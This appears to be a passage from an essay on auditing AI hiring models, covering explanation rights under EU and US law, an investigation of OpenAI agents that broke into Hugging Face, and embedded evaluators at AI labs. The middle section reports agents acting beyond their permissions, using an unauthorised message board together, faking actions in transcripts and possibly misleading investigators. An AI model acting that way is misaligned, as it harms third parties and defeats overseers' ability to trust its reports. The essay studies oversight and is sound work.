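| Karim | What change would have altered the outcome? Was the reason lawful? | The company's reasons, and tests on her own application | Little if the company runs the tests; otherwise a lawyer and an expert | A model to test, once she has the instruction and settings |
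| Freight company | What changes its decisions? Are its reasons defensible? | Its own records and thousands of test applications | An engineer, a statistician and an employment lawyer | A fixed copy that it can test without limit |
| Court and experts | Did the degree or the gap cause this rejection? Does the law allow that? | Preserved records, the exact weights and testimony | Expert reports, usually from both sides | The means for each expert to repeat the other's tests |
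| Regulator | Does the company treat groups differently? Did the fault begin in training? | Outcomes for all applicants, and the developer's training records | Permanent technical staff and powers to demand records | The model, but no outcomes or training records |
| Researchers and journalists | How does the model tend to behave? Where did the tendency come from? | Weights, computing power and, ideally, training data | Anything from one chip to a large cluster | Most of what they need to study the model, but not who uses it |

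Karim needs the least technical material. A statement that she would probably have advanced with a local degree would give her a case, but a list of active features would be useless to her. First, she needs to know that a model was involved and which one it was, and only the company can tell her. If she then had to commission her own tests, the computing would be cheap, because a model with seven billion weights runs on one good graphics card, but the lawyer and the expert would cost much more.

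The freight company is best placed to investigate, since it has the records and can test the model before rejecting anyone. But it also has a reason not to, because a test that finds bias creates evidence against the company. Its voluntary audits are therefore a weak safeguard unless someone outside the company can ask for the results.

A court rules on one rejection, and it can question the company's staff and order the company to produce its records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that investigators must be able to defend forensic findings against a challenge by showing that nobody altered the evidence and that others can reproduce the result. They consider conclusions drawn from outputs alone the hardest to get admitted in court. Their view makes sense when an investigator has to guess how a hidden system works, but applying it to Karim's case would undervalue the best evidence. Her expert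 can run the exact model on two versions of her application, and a judge can follow the result more easily than an argument about the model's internal circuits. Because the weights are public, the company's expert can repeat the experiment without anyone's permission.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) summarises the access that different auditors usually have. A company's own teams have white-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, and outside researchers, journalists and users can only send inputs and see outputs. Open weights let outside researchers examine the model as closely as the company can, but they don't give access to anything else. A regulator who wants to know whether the freight company passes over people with foreign degrees needs to see what happened to the other applicants.

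Regulators also have reason to ask where a tendency came from. If the same bias appears at twenty companies that use one model, the regulator should go to the developer rather than waste effort investigating each company separately. But the developer may be in another country and may have published the weights without the training data.

Journalists can sometimes investigate a system without seeing inside it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than White ones. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk regardless of race. The two sides could reach different conclusions from the same data because they defined fairness differently.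 Publishing the formula wouldn't have ended the dispute, because they disagreed about what the tool ought to achieve.

### What the law requires

European and American laws already give some people a right to reasons, and publishing a model's weights satisfies none of them.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. As Metikoš and van Domselaar point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025), the Court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision works, and said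 that the right's main purpose is to let people contest decisions.

The Court also held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A file of seven billion weights would fail for the same reason. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The freight company could find this out in minutes by running a counterfactual test on Karim's application.

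Dun & Bradstreet argued that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law cannot automatically rule out disclosure when trade secrets are at stake.

The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, as Metikoš and van Domselaar stress. The Court interpreted such decisions broadly in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A recruiter also read and rejected Karim's application, so the company could argue that the model only assisted.

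Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would suit her better, because it also covers systems that assist a human decision maker. It entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", if the decision seriously affected them and relied on a system that the act classes as high-risk. The act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applications. The organisation using the system must give the explanation, so Karim would ask the freight company rather than the developer.

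The act, adopted in 2024, set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so delaying the rules that define them could postpone the right in practice, even if the article keeps its own date.

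In the United States, people have the strongest right to reasons for a decision when they are refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

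That is close to requiring a faithful explanation. A lender that used a language model couldn't safely copy the model's written assessment into its letter, because such text often omits real influences on the decision. The lender would have to test which factors changed the decision. Federal law gives job applicants no similar general right, so an American applicant in Karim's position might have to sue for discrimination before she learned anything.

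These laws all require a particular organisation to tell a particular person something understandable about one decision. The weights come from the developer and are the same for everyone who applies. They could help the freight company work out what to tell Karim, or help her check what it told her, but the company would still have to write to her.

The European laws do not specify how faithful an explanation must be. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to judge whether a case deserves review and then to write reasons for its assessment. Lawyers usually find such a specific explanation more useful than a general account of how a system works. But it may be untrue, for the same reasons that the assessment of Karim may be. A plausible but false explanation could lead her to contest the employment gap when the foreign degree was the real reason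 for the decision.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn about an AI system's behaviour when they can't run the model. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks, and OpenAI let the three researchers investigate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

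The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The two sides first planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to address gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

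The investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. But OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions at some length.

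Wijk and colleagues checked whether this material was complete. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Karim's expert could check the freight company's log in a similar way, by sampling rejection letters and looking for the matching entries.

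Other weaknesses were harder to fix. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had deliberately faked. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them.

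The investigation established a good deal about what the agents did. The evidence about why they did it is weaker because much of it comes from the agents' written reasoning. With the main model, the investigators could have restarted an agent from the moment it found the message board, removed one message, and seen whether it still joined the attack. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

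Publishing the model's weights would have made the missing experiments possible, but it would not have supplied the transcripts and messages, which were the inquiry's main evidence and which only OpenAI held. It would also have given everyone a model that had recently helped break into another company's systems.

The inquiry depended on OpenAI's agreement. California's law on powerful AI models requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that it defined these too narrowly to cover this one. The investigators reported that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they marked.

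### Evaluators inside the companies

After the breach, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models behave, and Goodfire works on interpretability.

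Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release, when a dangerous model might already have been working inside the company for months. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. This argument applies equally to open-weight models, since people download the finished product.

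The terms differ considerably between the companies, and between assessors at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
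| What they examine | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | A few models, their raw chains of thought, and selected tests and transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can seek redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

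In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. Transluce says its arrangement is not comparable. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the refusals affected its conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and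 that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for worthwhile investigations but has not kept Altman's promise.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives it broader access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it lists the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

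Readers of that report therefore know roughly what is missing, but nobody outside the two organisations can check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. If an audit has to rest on evidence others can check, this one qualifies only in part. METR says that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, so someone with different views about AI might have read it differently.

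These evaluators work at the companies that build the models and study whether powerful models deceive people or escape control. None of them works at a freight company or examines cases like Karim's. The arrangements matter to her mainly as an example of how a regulator or court-appointed expert might examine records that a company doesn't want to publish.

### Public release or controlled inspection

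Public weights make auditors independent in a way no contract can. A researcher who downloads a model doesn't need the developer to approve the questions, the staff or the report. An embedded evaluator who annoys the company may not be invited back, even if the contract forbids a veto. With public weights, others can also repeat the work on the same file years later and find any errors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

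Auditors given controlled access can see evidence that an ordinary release leaves out. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that public transparency can't by itself justify trust in the most powerful models, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to examine training processes, governance records and internal uses of AI, and to interview staff. Companies already give financial auditors similar confidential access to their accounts.

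Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the answer as well as relevant experience. To guard against captive auditors, Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and set up a body to audit the auditors. They also propose four levels of assurance, but say that the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. For now, an inspection depends partly on the company's honesty.

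Some secrets have a better claim to protection than others. A developer's training methods may be valuable trade secrets, but the freight company's instruction to its model is probably a paragraph of ordinary English. The company might say that applicants would exploit the instruction if they knew it, but even that would only justify showing it to a judge in private, not withholding it from everyone.

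Privacy is a stronger reason. To find out whether the company treats foreign degrees differently, somebody has to see other people's applications, which those applicants never agreed to make public. Training data can also contain personal information, and publishing a model may expose it. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people recovered training text from models they could only query.

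The risk of misuse depends on the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the file back. Publishing a model with seven billion weights that sorts job applications adds little danger, because many similar models are already available. If a model can break into well-defended computer systems, the risk of misuse could be a decisive objection to publishing its weights, however useful they might be to auditors.

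Inspectors can also cause harm. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator might leak a developer's secrets, carry knowledge from one company to another, or misuse a version of a model that has no safeguards. They think companies can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. These measures take staff time, which a large AI company can spare more easily than a freight company.

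Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with many outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. A hiring case can use both. Karim's expert could test the public weights and publish every result, while a court-appointed expert examined the company's logs and the other applications in confidence. If the company had rented a closed model instead, the court could order it to let both experts query the model through the company's account, though the provider might have changed the model by then.
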